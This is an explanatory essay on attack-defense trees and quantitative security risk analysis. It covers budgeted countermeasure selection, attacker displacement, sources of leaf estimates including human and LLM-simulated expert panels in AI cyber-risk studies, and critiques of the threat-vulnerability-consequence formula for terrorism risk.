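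It also makes the order of moves in the tree unimportant as long as actions are free. An extra action then never hurts the player who takes it, so both sides can use every action they have, and neither gains by waiting to see what the other does.

The equivalence does not cover outcomes that are good for both sides, such as the attacker buying what he wants from the defender, or bad for both, such as a failed attack that still does damage. Kordy and colleagues left these cases to later work, along with outcomes that are a matter of degree and games with hidden information. Their games also end after one play, so they don't represent an attacker who returns knowing which countermeasures he will meet.

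### Moving the attacker to another route

Suppose the organization is considering three defenses for the records store: a one-time code at login, encryption of the backup copies, and a second person's approval for exports. An attacker can defeat any one of them for $30,000, by tricking an employee into revealing the code, stealing the encryption key, or bribing the approver. This figure is invented too. Under the cost rules, each defense adds $30,000 to the cost of one leaf. Without the defenses, route A costs $35,000 and route B costs $50,000.

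| Defense | Route A | Route B | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Encryption (backup copy) | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| One-time code (login check) | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Approval (export filter) | 65 | 80 | 65 |

Encryption has no effect on an attacker who wants the cheapest route, because he would not have stolen a backup. The code raises the cost of route A by 30, but the attacker's cost rises by only 15 because he can switch to route B, which security analysts call displacement.

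Displacement can even increase thefts, because an attempt on route B is four times as likely to succeed. Suppose 100 attackers would each have tried route A once, committing an average of 0.05 thefts in total. If the code moves them all to route B, the average rises to 0.2. The code reduces thefts only if more than three quarters of them give up instead of paying the extra $15,000. An analyst who looked only at the cheapest route would count the code as an improvement however many attackers give up.

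Approval raises the cost of both routes because both go through the export filter. Buying the code and encryption together would produce the same route costs, 65 and 80. But the two plans would differ if an attacker found a way to get records out without passing the filter or the approver, perhaps by photographing a screen. If this cost almost nothing, the cheapest route would cost 55 under the code and encryption plan but only 25 under the approval plan, the same as with no new defense.

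Real designs can also rely heavily on one layer. Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, studied a cloud service for controlling satellites from the ground, using a tree that includes accidental failures as well as attacks and defenses. They list 22 minimal cut sets. The same defense, segmentation, is the only effective one for ten of these, and another six have no defense.

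The ten cut sets are all the possible pairs of five attack steps, so their number partly reflects how finely the analysts divided the attack. Soltani and colleagues also give no probabilities, so the ten together could matter less than a single one of the others. Still, if segmentation failed, all ten would be open at once. One entry in the list looks wrong. It combines a password, a user name and a third event, with multi-factor authentication as the defense, but the third event is also listed alone as a cut set with no defense. If that second listing is correct, the larger set is not minimal, and multi-factor authentication would not prevent the top event.

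### Choosing defenses within a budget

The organization may be able to afford several defenses, but not all of them. Muller, Harpes and Muller, in *Fast and Optimal Countermeasure Selection for Attack Defence Trees*, note that a security control can cost more than it saves, especially when the risk it reduces is small. Trying every combination would find the best set, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional defense considered.

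*How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Widel, 2017) instead uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. The method first uses the tree to list the possible attacks and the defenses that would counter each one. Each defense gets a variable that is 1 if the defender buys that defense and 0 if not. A solver then finds the values that best meet the defender's objective within the budget. The objective might be to minimize the number of attacks left without a defense, or to maximize the cost of the cheapest remaining attack.

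The second objective is easy to write down for the records store. Suppose the code costs the organization $10,000, encryption $20,000 and approval $40,000. Let c, e and a be the variables for the three defenses, and let m be the cost of the cheapest route. Assume that an attacker who meets two of the defenses has to pay to defeat both. The solver makes m as large as possible, subject to

m ≤ 35 + 30c + 30a

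m ≤ 50 + 30e + 30a

10c + 20e + 40a ≤ budget

The first two lines are the costs of routes A and B. The best purchases, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Budget | Best purchase | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 35 |
| 10 | Code | 50 |
| 30 | Code and encryption | 65 |
| 50 | Code and approval | 80 |
| 70 | All three | 95 |

Encryption adds nothing by itself, but it adds 15 to the cost of the cheapest route once the code has made that route B. Ranking the defenses one at a time would miss this. Buying in stages can also lead to a worse result. If the organization spends $30,000 on the code and encryption and later receives another $20,000, it can't afford approval. If it had planned for $50,000 from the start, it would have skipped encryption and made the cheapest route cost 80 instead of 65.

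An objective that minimizes the number of undefended attacks would give routes A and B equal weight, even though route B is more likely to succeed.

Barbara Kordy, who now publishes as Barbara Fila, and Wojciech Widel tried this kind of selection on a more realistic problem. *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters* uses their software tool, OSEAD, to analyze a case in which householders tamper with their electricity meters to lower the recorded usage. Widel (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, bases his tree for electricity theft on an attack tree that the US Department of Energy had analyzed. Fila and Widel (2020) return to the selection problem in *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures*. A case study like the one on meters can show that the method works on a tree somebody would actually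 use, but we would need records of real tampering to find out whether the selected countermeasures reduce theft.

### Who moves first

The budget calculation assumes that the attacker sees the defenses before he picks a route. Suppose the organization has $20,000, enough for either the code or encryption but not both. It wants to make the attack as expensive as possible, and the attacker wants the opposite. Once he has picked a route, he pays to defeat whatever defense he meets there. The result depends on who knows what:

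- If the attacker sees the defense first, the organization should buy the code. He takes route B and pays $50,000.
- If the organization sees the attacker's route in time to respond, it can defend that route. The attacker takes route A, because $65,000 is less than the $80,000 he would pay on route B.
- If neither side sees the other's choice, the organization should choose at random, buying the code with probability 3/4 and encryption with probability 1/4. Either route then costs the attacker $57,500 on average.

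Hiding the choice is therefore worth $7,500 to the organization, and being able to respond is worth $15,000. If the organization could afford approval, the attacker would pay $65,000 in all three cases. Approval adds the same amount to both routes, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing about it.

Secrecy is hard to rely on because anyone who tries to log in will discover the login code, though a thief may not know that a backup is encrypted until he has stolen it. If the organization randomly chooses encryption and the attacker finds out, he takes route A for $35,000. If the organization had openly bought the code instead, he would have had to pay at least $50,000.

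## Putting numbers on the leaves of an attack tree

The leaf values for the records store are invented, but an organization with a real store needs real values. An analyst can often look up a component's failure rate for a fault tree, but usually has to estimate each value in an attack tree from a combination of incident records, attack exercises, prices and expert opinion, and may have to settle for a rating such as "low" or "high".

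### Why attack probabilities are harder to find

An operator can calculate a pump's failure rate from the number of failures and the hours of use, both of which are in the maintenance log. To calculate the pass probability of a login check, the analyst needs the numbers of successful and total attempts, but often nobody knows either number. Steiner and Liggesmeyer, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, explain that companies keep most successful attacks secret because they fear losing their customers' trust. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes. Targets can report only the attacks they detect.

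Unnoticed and unreported attempts can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts pass the records store's login check, so the true pass probability is 0.1. If the organization notices 20 of the successes and 300 of the failures, the estimate from its own records is 20/320 ≈ 0.06. If the press reports 10 of the successes and 5 of the failures, the estimate from news stories is 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

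Even complete records would not cover a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. A filter with an undiscovered flaw could block a thousand attempts, just as a sound one would, and then fail against the next attacker. Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly only steals them. An analyst who knew exactly how often its encryption step had worked would still know little about its current attacks.

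Steiner and Liggesmeyer point out that the steps on an attack route are not independent events, because an attacker who succeeds at the first step will probably try the next. They suggest giving a probability to the whole route instead of to each leaf. This avoids assuming independence, but the analyst can no longer see which layer contributes most to the result.

### Why cost, time and skill are often easier

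An analyst can learn from a single burglary roughly how long the job took, what tools it required and how skilled the burglar was, but almost nothing about how often such burglaries succeed, because that takes data on many attempts. Some attack steps also have a market price. For example, criminals known as initial access brokers specialize in stealing passwords and selling them, so an analyst can estimate the cost of the login leaf from what they charge.

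In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) prefer probability because it always has an explicit definition, whereas a single cost figure has to put time, money and knowledge into the same unit. They contrast their approach with a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and others, which draws on more than 12,000 real incidents and defines a bottleneck as a step that takes at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. By that test, every leaf of the records store is a bottleneck, since even the export filter accounts for 20 percent of route B's cost. The test is more useful for attacks with many steps.

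### Comparing the sources

Each source of leaf values measures something different:

| Source | What it measures | Main bias | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | What real attackers did to real targets | Failed, unnoticed and secret attacks are missing | Often within a year |
| Timed attack exercises | How long skilled people take, or how often they succeed | Testers differ from real attackers in skill, patience and fear of arrest | When the system or the attackers' tools change |
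| Prices | What buyers pay for a tool, a password or a vulnerability | Prices depend on demand as well as difficulty | As the market changes |
| Structured expert judgment | What informed people believe | Overconfidence and shared assumptions | When new evidence appears, though a new study may take months |
| Rating scales | The order of the leaves, from least to most likely | Raters interpret the words differently | Slowly, because each rating covers a wide range |

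An exercise is the most direct way to measure a layer, but small exercises are weak evidence of a low pass probability. If testers make 20 independent attempts on the export filter and all fail, the true pass probability could still be as high as 0.14, because such a filter would stop all 20 about one time in twenty. The organization would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to show with the same confidence that the probability is below 0.01.

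Times also need interpretation. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, gives the time the fastest human team took to solve each task. Murray and colleagues consider this a reasonable but noisy measure of difficulty, since a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. An analyst who used the fastest team's time for an ordinary criminal would also underestimate how long the attack takes.

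Prices can mislead in a similar way. BountyBench, another test for AI systems, uses 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards. Murray and colleagues found that the reward's size did not always match the task's difficulty. A company may pay a lot for an easily found flaw that could do great damage. Tools also tend to become cheaper and easier to get, as Steiner and Liggesmeyer note, so an old price is likely to overstate what an attacker must spend now.

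### Why ratings cannot be multiplied

Some analysts rate the likelihood of each leaf as low, medium or high, then replace the words with 1, 2 and 3. These numbers only rank the ratings. A leaf rated high isn't necessarily three times as likely as one rated low, so 1, 2 and 5 would be equally good labels.

Suppose one route has two medium steps and another has a low step and a high step. Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 gives products of 4 and 3, so the first route looks more likely to succeed. Scoring them as 1, 2 and 5 gives 4 and 5, which reverses the order, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

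Steiner and Liggesmeyer combine ratings such as low, medium and high by taking the minimum at an AND gate and the maximum at an OR gate, so only the order of the ratings matters. They keep these ratings separate from the probabilities of random failures, and warn that finer numerical values may add only "fictitious precision". But the minimum ignores the benefit of several layers, because ten medium steps together still count as medium. It can also rank routes wrongly. If low, medium and high meant probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, a route with two medium steps would succeed with probability 0.01 and a route with one low and one high step with probability 0.025, yet the minimum rates the first route higher.

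Ratings such as "low" and "medium" are suitable for a first sorting of the leaves. An analyst who wants to calculate with them should define each word as a range of probabilities before anyone uses it. For example, if "medium" means 0.05 to 0.2, and the second step's probability is conditional on the first step succeeding, two medium steps both succeed with a probability between 0.0025 and 0.04.

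### Asking experts

When measurements are missing, analysts often use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning, and revise. Murray and colleagues used a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For the records store's backup leaf, it could work as follows:

1. The analyst writes an exact question, such as "If a professional thief who knows where the backups are makes one attempt to obtain a copy, how likely is he to succeed?"
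2. The experts practice on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst already knows.
3. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and his confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
4. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons with a facilitator, who looks for misunderstandings as well as disagreements.
5. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
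6. The analyst combines the second set.

Calibration questions show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow. If an expert gives 80 percent ranges for 20 questions, about 16 of the ranges should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about one time in 400.

The analyst can use these results to train the experts or to weight them. The SaferAI studies, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, used the calibration exercises as training and weighted every expert equally. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts whose ranges on the calibration questions are both accurate and narrow. Suppose three experts estimate the backup leaf's probability at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12. With equal weights, the average is 0.06. If the third expert did poorly on the calibration questions and the weights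 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.038. Route B's success probability would then be 0.0019 instead of 0.003.

Weighting some experts' estimates more than others is worthwhile only if the calibration questions resemble the real question. A person who accurately estimates how many companies reported a breach last year may still be poor at judging whether a thief could bribe a backup operator, and questions like the latter rarely have known answers to calibrate against.

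The SaferAI team tested its human experts in two indirect ways. In one, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This shows that he could recognize bad estimates, but the test involved only one expert and doesn't show that the other nine estimates were accurate.

The other test used nine experts. The researchers reasoned that someone whose best guess is far from the group's average should be less certain and give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much more sensibly than others. The researchers acknowledge that this measures consistency with the group, and the whole group could be wrong.

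### The SaferAI studies

The nine experts were helping to estimate how much AI systems increase the damage from cyberattacks. The team modeled nine attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. In each model, expected annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

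Murray and colleagues decided against using attack trees for the third factor because a tree for one computer network might not represent others, data on particular network designs are scarce, and a large tree would need too many expert estimates. They instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one computer to another. Each model includes only the tactics an attack requires, so one large AND gate joins them. Where experts needed more detail, the team divided a tactic into techniques joined by AND, OR or "choice" gates. The attacker can try every technique under an OR gate but only one under a choice gate.

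Each tactic's probability is conditional on success at the previous one, so the team could multiply the values without assuming that the layers are independent. This makes estimation harder for the experts, who must give a single figure for a tactic even if the attacker uses it several times.

The team first estimated the values without AI from historical data, and an expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, the team took five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench or BountyBench. For each task, the experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve it and all easier tasks but would usually fail at harder ones. They then estimated how likely the step would be to succeed if attackers had that system. Their answers link test scores to probabilities, and the analyst can interpolate between them. The team had tried the idea earlier in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative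 Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot about criminals attacking large corporations.

The work was demanding because a model with ten factors and five tasks per factor needs up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, all with ranges and reasons. The researchers skipped factors whose value without AI was at least 85 percent. They approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part, and covered only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business.

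To combine the estimates, the team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every value from that expert's distributions. Mixing experts within a run would give a different answer. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a probability of 0.1 and a pessimist gives each 0.5. Calculating the success probability for each expert and then averaging gives (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. Averaging each step first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is too low because it ignores that an expert who worries about one step tends to worry about the other.

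Expected damage was higher with AI systems as capable as the best in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

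In the two models where expected damage fell, the cause may lie partly in the method. The estimates for these models came from simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original ones. For quantities, the team used a distribution with the mean

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose an attack without AI most likely causes $2 million in damage, but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $27 million. The mean is $6 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $3 million for an attack with AI, but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $3 million even though the estimate for a typical attack has gone up.

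The link from test scores to attack steps is also weak. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the researchers calls the reliance on two tests probably the main limitation and reports that some experts found a task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. Neither test measures how well an AI system deceives people, for example, though several of the attacks depend on deception. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. The structure of the models and the published reasons seem more useful at this stage, because critics can point to the values they dispute.

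An alternative is to ask experts about the outcome directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI systems gained certain abilities. A direct question lets experts account for attack routes missing from the tree, while a detailed model makes each question easier and shows where the risk comes from. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate small steps may each imagine a different attack, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

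### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, the SaferAI team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of human experts. They wrote five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists, had Claude answer as each one, and asked a human expert to check the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities that attack steps would succeed were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Overall, the human experts still expected a much larger increase in damage from AI, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

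*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. The study hid one AI system's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, gave a panel of five simulated experts the results of other systems, and asked them to estimate the hidden rate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three sets of tasks. Guessing the other systems' average success rate gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the tasks.

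These results do not transfer easily to an attack tree. The panel had a list of similar systems with known results, which an analyst rarely has for burglars or backup copies. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation with the true values on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. They take this as evidence that the panel uses relevant information, but it also shows how much the panel's accuracy depends on that information. An error of 5 percentage points is small for a success rate of 50 percent, but it is larger than the value of the records store's backup leaf.

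Another objection is that one model given five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions, because the answers all come from the same training and may share the same mistakes, much as two layers from one manufacturer may share a fault. The simulated experts in the SaferAI study disagreed less than the human ones, and a second round did not improve their estimates. They also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, which contradicts the premise of the question.

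The main advantage of simulated experts is that an analyst can repeat the exercise with little time and effort. Lorenz and Fritz say a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. A major assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years. When simulated and human experts disagreed about one value in the ransomware model, Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it, and ran the panel again. Simulated experts may be more useful for finding ambiguous questions before a human study than for replacing the study.

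### Which leaf most deserves better data

No organization can study every leaf closely, so Murray and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to find the values whose uncertainty affects the result most. Sometimes one step affects the result much more than the others. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for example, identifies the main bottleneck for a highly destructive worm as the development of "elite exploits", which spread without any action by the user.

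The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one leaf at a time and keeps the others at their best estimates. Suppose the organization trusts its pass probabilities for the login check, authorization check and export filter to within a factor of 2 in either direction. It has almost no evidence about the backups, so that value could be wrong by a factor of 4. All the costs could be wrong by a factor of 2. These ranges are made up, like the values.

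| Leaf | Range of pass probability | Likeliest route's success probability | Range of cost (thousands of dollars) | Cheapest route's cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login check | 0.05–0.2 | 0.002 | 5–20 | 30–45 |
| Authorization check | 0.05–0.2 | 0.002 | 7.5–30 | 27.5–50 |
| Backup copy | 0.01–0.16 | 0.0005–0.008 | 20–80 | 30–35 |
| Export filter | 0.025–0.1 | 0.001–0.004 | 5–20 | 30–45 |

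If the attacker chooses the route most likely to succeed, better data would be most useful for the backup leaf. Uncertainty about that leaf alone could change his estimated chance of success by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 4 for the export filter. Varying the login and authorization checks within their ranges has no effect, because route B remains at least as likely to succeed.

The export filter is still the most valuable layer to improve. The backup leaf ranks first for measurement only because the organization knows so little about it. If the backup leaf's pass probability were also known to within a factor of 2, it would tie with the filter in the measurement ranking.

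If the attacker wants the cheapest route, the authorization check matters most and the backup leaf least. Route A is cheaper by the best estimates, so the price of stealing a backup matters only if it falls below $25,000.

Changing one leaf at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If the backup leaf turned out to be 0.01, both routes would be equally likely to succeed, and an error in the login or authorization value could then change the result. The organization should therefore repeat the calculation after each new measurement.

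Testers would need about 384 independent attempts at the backup leaf to estimate a pass probability of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. If each attempt cost them as much as it costs the attacker, the total would be about $15 million. The organization could spend less by dividing the leaf into parts it can check, such as how many people can reach the copies and whether anyone would notice a missing one, and asking experts only about the rest.

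## Estimating attack frequency or assuming an attempt

The leaf values of the records store give a conditional success probability, the probability that an attack succeeds if somebody attempts it. They don't say how many thefts to expect in a year, because that also depends on how often people try. The usual formula is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × consequence

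If attacks can happen more than once a year, the expected number of attempts replaces the probability of an attempt. Analysts can instead assume an attempt and report only the last two terms. Their product is the conditional risk, or the average loss per attempt.

An attacker who takes route B through the records store succeeds with probability 0.002. Suppose a theft would cost the organization $10 million, another invented figure. The conditional risk is then $20,000 per attempt, but the annual loss could be almost anything:

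| Attempts per year | Expected thefts per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 0.002 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | $200,000 |
| 100 | 0.2 | $2 million |

The range of attempt rates changes the answer by a factor of 1,000. Uncertainty about the backup leaf, the least certain of the four, changes the most likely route's success probability by a factor of only 16. If an analyst studies the leaves carefully but guesses the attempt rate, the answer therefore depends mostly on the guess. Murray and colleagues found that experts also have trouble estimating such rates.

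### Where the formula works

According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), forecasters of floods on the Thames used the formula in the nineteenth century, long before analysts applied it to terrorism. For a flood, the threat is the probability that the river exceeds a given flow in a year, the vulnerability is the probability that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the resulting loss. Flow records may cover only 50 to 100 years, so analysts extend them with geological traces of earlier floods. The Council judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, although even a mature assessment can be uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

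Cybersecurity has a version of the formula called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk the way insurers do. The analyst estimates ranges for attack frequency, vulnerability and loss size, then combines them by Monte Carlo simulation.

Unlike a flood, a burglary may well happen because a defense is weak, such as when a guard is away. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula can misdirect spending when US officials use it to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, repeat one of his main points: the formula omits correlations among its terms, and these correlations can reverse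 a ranking.

Multiplying attack frequency by average vulnerability can rank risks wrongly when attackers choose when to attack. In an invented example, one office has 10 attempted break-ins a year and another has 6, and each has an average vulnerability of 0.02. Multiplying gives 0.2 successful break-ins a year at the first office and 0.12 at the second. But the second office has a guard only every other week. No attempts succeed while he is there, and 4 percent succeed while he is away. If burglars can see when he is away, they make all six attempts in those weeks, and the expected number of successful break-ins is 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 a year, which is higher than at the first office.

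Here the analyst could correct the formula by using 0.04, the vulnerability at the times when burglars come. The National Research Council accepts that such conditional values can, in principle, still be multiplied, but it thinks the formula can't represent feedback so simply. For example, if the second office hired a guard for every week, the number of attempts at both offices might change.

### What the attacker knows

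Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Cox develop the criticism in a longer article, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Its first examples concern an attacker who has seen the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, he carries out the third, and the ranking is wrong because he saw it. If he instead trusts the experts and picks whichever attack they rank first, any ranking would prove right, even a random one.

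In another of their examples, an attacker may wait until his chance of success is good enough, which also affects the conditional success probability. The average chance among actual attacks then depends on his patience. Suppose the records store's 0.002 is an average over days, with each day's value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.004. Someone who attacks on a random day succeeds with probability 0.002. Someone who can tell when the value is at least 0.003, and waits for such a day, succeeds with an average probability of 0.0035 after waiting about four days. An analyst who leaves the attempt rate out of the formula therefore still has to consider how attackers choose when to attack.

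Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can do his own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

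A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends protecting heavily against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead. Protecting against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves

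0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If he can research both plans, he attacks only when he knows that one will work. The expected deaths in each case follow from the same figures, assuming that he picks A if both would work:

| Defense | He learns nothing new | He learns whether B will work | He learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
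| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender may not know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend the plan with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting lightly against both. This leads to 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker learns nothing, but saves 198,000 lives if he learns about both plans.

They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since he may then find that neither works and stay at home. Their own numbers do not support this. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but fewer attempts mean less risk only if the remaining ones are no more dangerous. Here every attack he still makes succeeds, so without defenses the expected deaths are higher than if he had learned nothing.

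### The dispute over the bioterrorism model

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has assessed the risk of bioterrorism every two years since 2006. In its first model, experts supplied a probability for each decision a terrorist would make, such as which agent to use. A National Academies committee that included Brown reviewed the model. In a draft report, which DHS (2008) quotes in a reply, the committee objected that for such complex problems the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It proposed a decision model in which the terrorist picks whatever does the most damage, and advised against using the DHS model for decisions until the department had corrected the model's faults.

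DHS replied that specialists disagree about whether probabilistic risk assessment suits terrorism. It had asked two of them, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll their colleagues and review the literature. DHS also denied having ignored the terrorists' intelligence, saying that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists want and how they make decisions. It called the committee's alternative unrealistic because a biological attack has many complicated steps, and terrorists cannot know which choices will do the most harm when even the US government's models do not always predict it. DHS said the relevant measure was the damage terrorists expect to do, and it had no data on that.

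The last objection is a good one, because a model with an all-knowing attacker shows the worst he could do, which is useful for planning but may be a poor forecast. DHS also points out that a simpler decision analysis, which it ran alongside the main model, confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This evidence is weaker, since both analyses came from the same department and could agree because they shared the same mistakes.

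In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and others defended assigning probabilities to attacks, arguing that it is not fundamentally different from assigning them to natural hazards. When Brown and Cox disagreed, Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take into account what they do not know themselves. An analyst can allow for the possibility that an attacker has researched a particular plan without knowing what the attacker found.

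They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than chance. That research has little bearing on common crimes, for which an analyst may have thousands of past attempts to count. The case against estimating attack probabilities is strongest when attackers are few and well informed.

The National Research Council's 2010 review covered more of the department's work and took a position between the two sides. It found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to organize an analysis, but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It also cited a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, who had led the *Reactor Safety Study*, that the study's assumption of random failures was surely not valid for deliberate human action.

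The Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose security grants the review covered, effectively dropped vulnerability from the formula by setting it to 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it had too few staff to assess them all. In most programs, it then gave threat a weight of 20 percent and consequence 80 percent. The Council observed that the result was roughly a measure of population. With vulnerability fixed, a city that doubled its protection would appear to be at the same risk as before.

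### What a conditional figure leaves out

Leaving out the attempt rate has a similar effect on the assessment of deterrence. A measure that halves the number of attempts halves the expected number of thefts, but it leaves the conditional risk unchanged if the remaining attempts are no different. The conditional risk can even rise. Suppose nine amateurs and one expert try route A each year, with the pass probabilities used earlier for the two groups. A notice that the organization prosecutes intruders deters all the amateurs. Expected thefts fall slightly, from 0.0973 to 0.0968 a year, but the average conditional success probability rises tenfold, from 0.0097 to 0.0968, because only the expert is left.

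Brown and Cox point out that deterrence plays no part in the analysis of safety systems, since it can't prevent a pump from failing. They suggest that defenders could sometimes reduce the threat by publishing credible information about their countermeasures.

A conditional figure for one target also cannot show where deterred attackers go instead. Brown and Cox give an example in which the defender's records look like this:

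| | Attack type A | Attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender sees only the first row and decides to protect against type A. But type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder only because the elite attackers have nearly always chosen A. If the new protection drove every attacker to type B, and each group kept its success rate for that type, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29 to 49 percent. The misleading 46 and 11 percent are conditional success probabilities, so assuming an attempt would not have avoided the mistake. The defender needs separate success rates for each group.

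The conditional risk also covers only one attempt, and an attacker who can easily repeat route B is much more likely to succeed eventually. Comparing the store's $20,000 with an annual budget in effect assumes exactly one attempt a year, which understates the risk if there are really a hundred.

For the same reason, a conditional probability cannot be compared directly with an accident rate. Suppose employees accidentally send the records to the wrong person about once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. If each theft attempt on route B has a 0.002 chance of success, theft is the bigger problem only if there are more than 25 attempts a year.

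### Paying to stop attacks nobody makes

Ranking attacks by conditional risk can lead an organization to spend most of its money on severe attacks that almost never happen. Suppose a thief could tunnel into the building where the records store keeps its servers, and that half of such attempts would succeed. The conditional risk is $5 million, 250 times as much as for route B. If people try route B ten times a year and the tunnel once in 10,000 years, the expected annual losses are $200,000 for route B and $500 for the tunnel. An organization that spent $100,000 a year on detecting tunnels would be spending 200 times the most it could expect to save.

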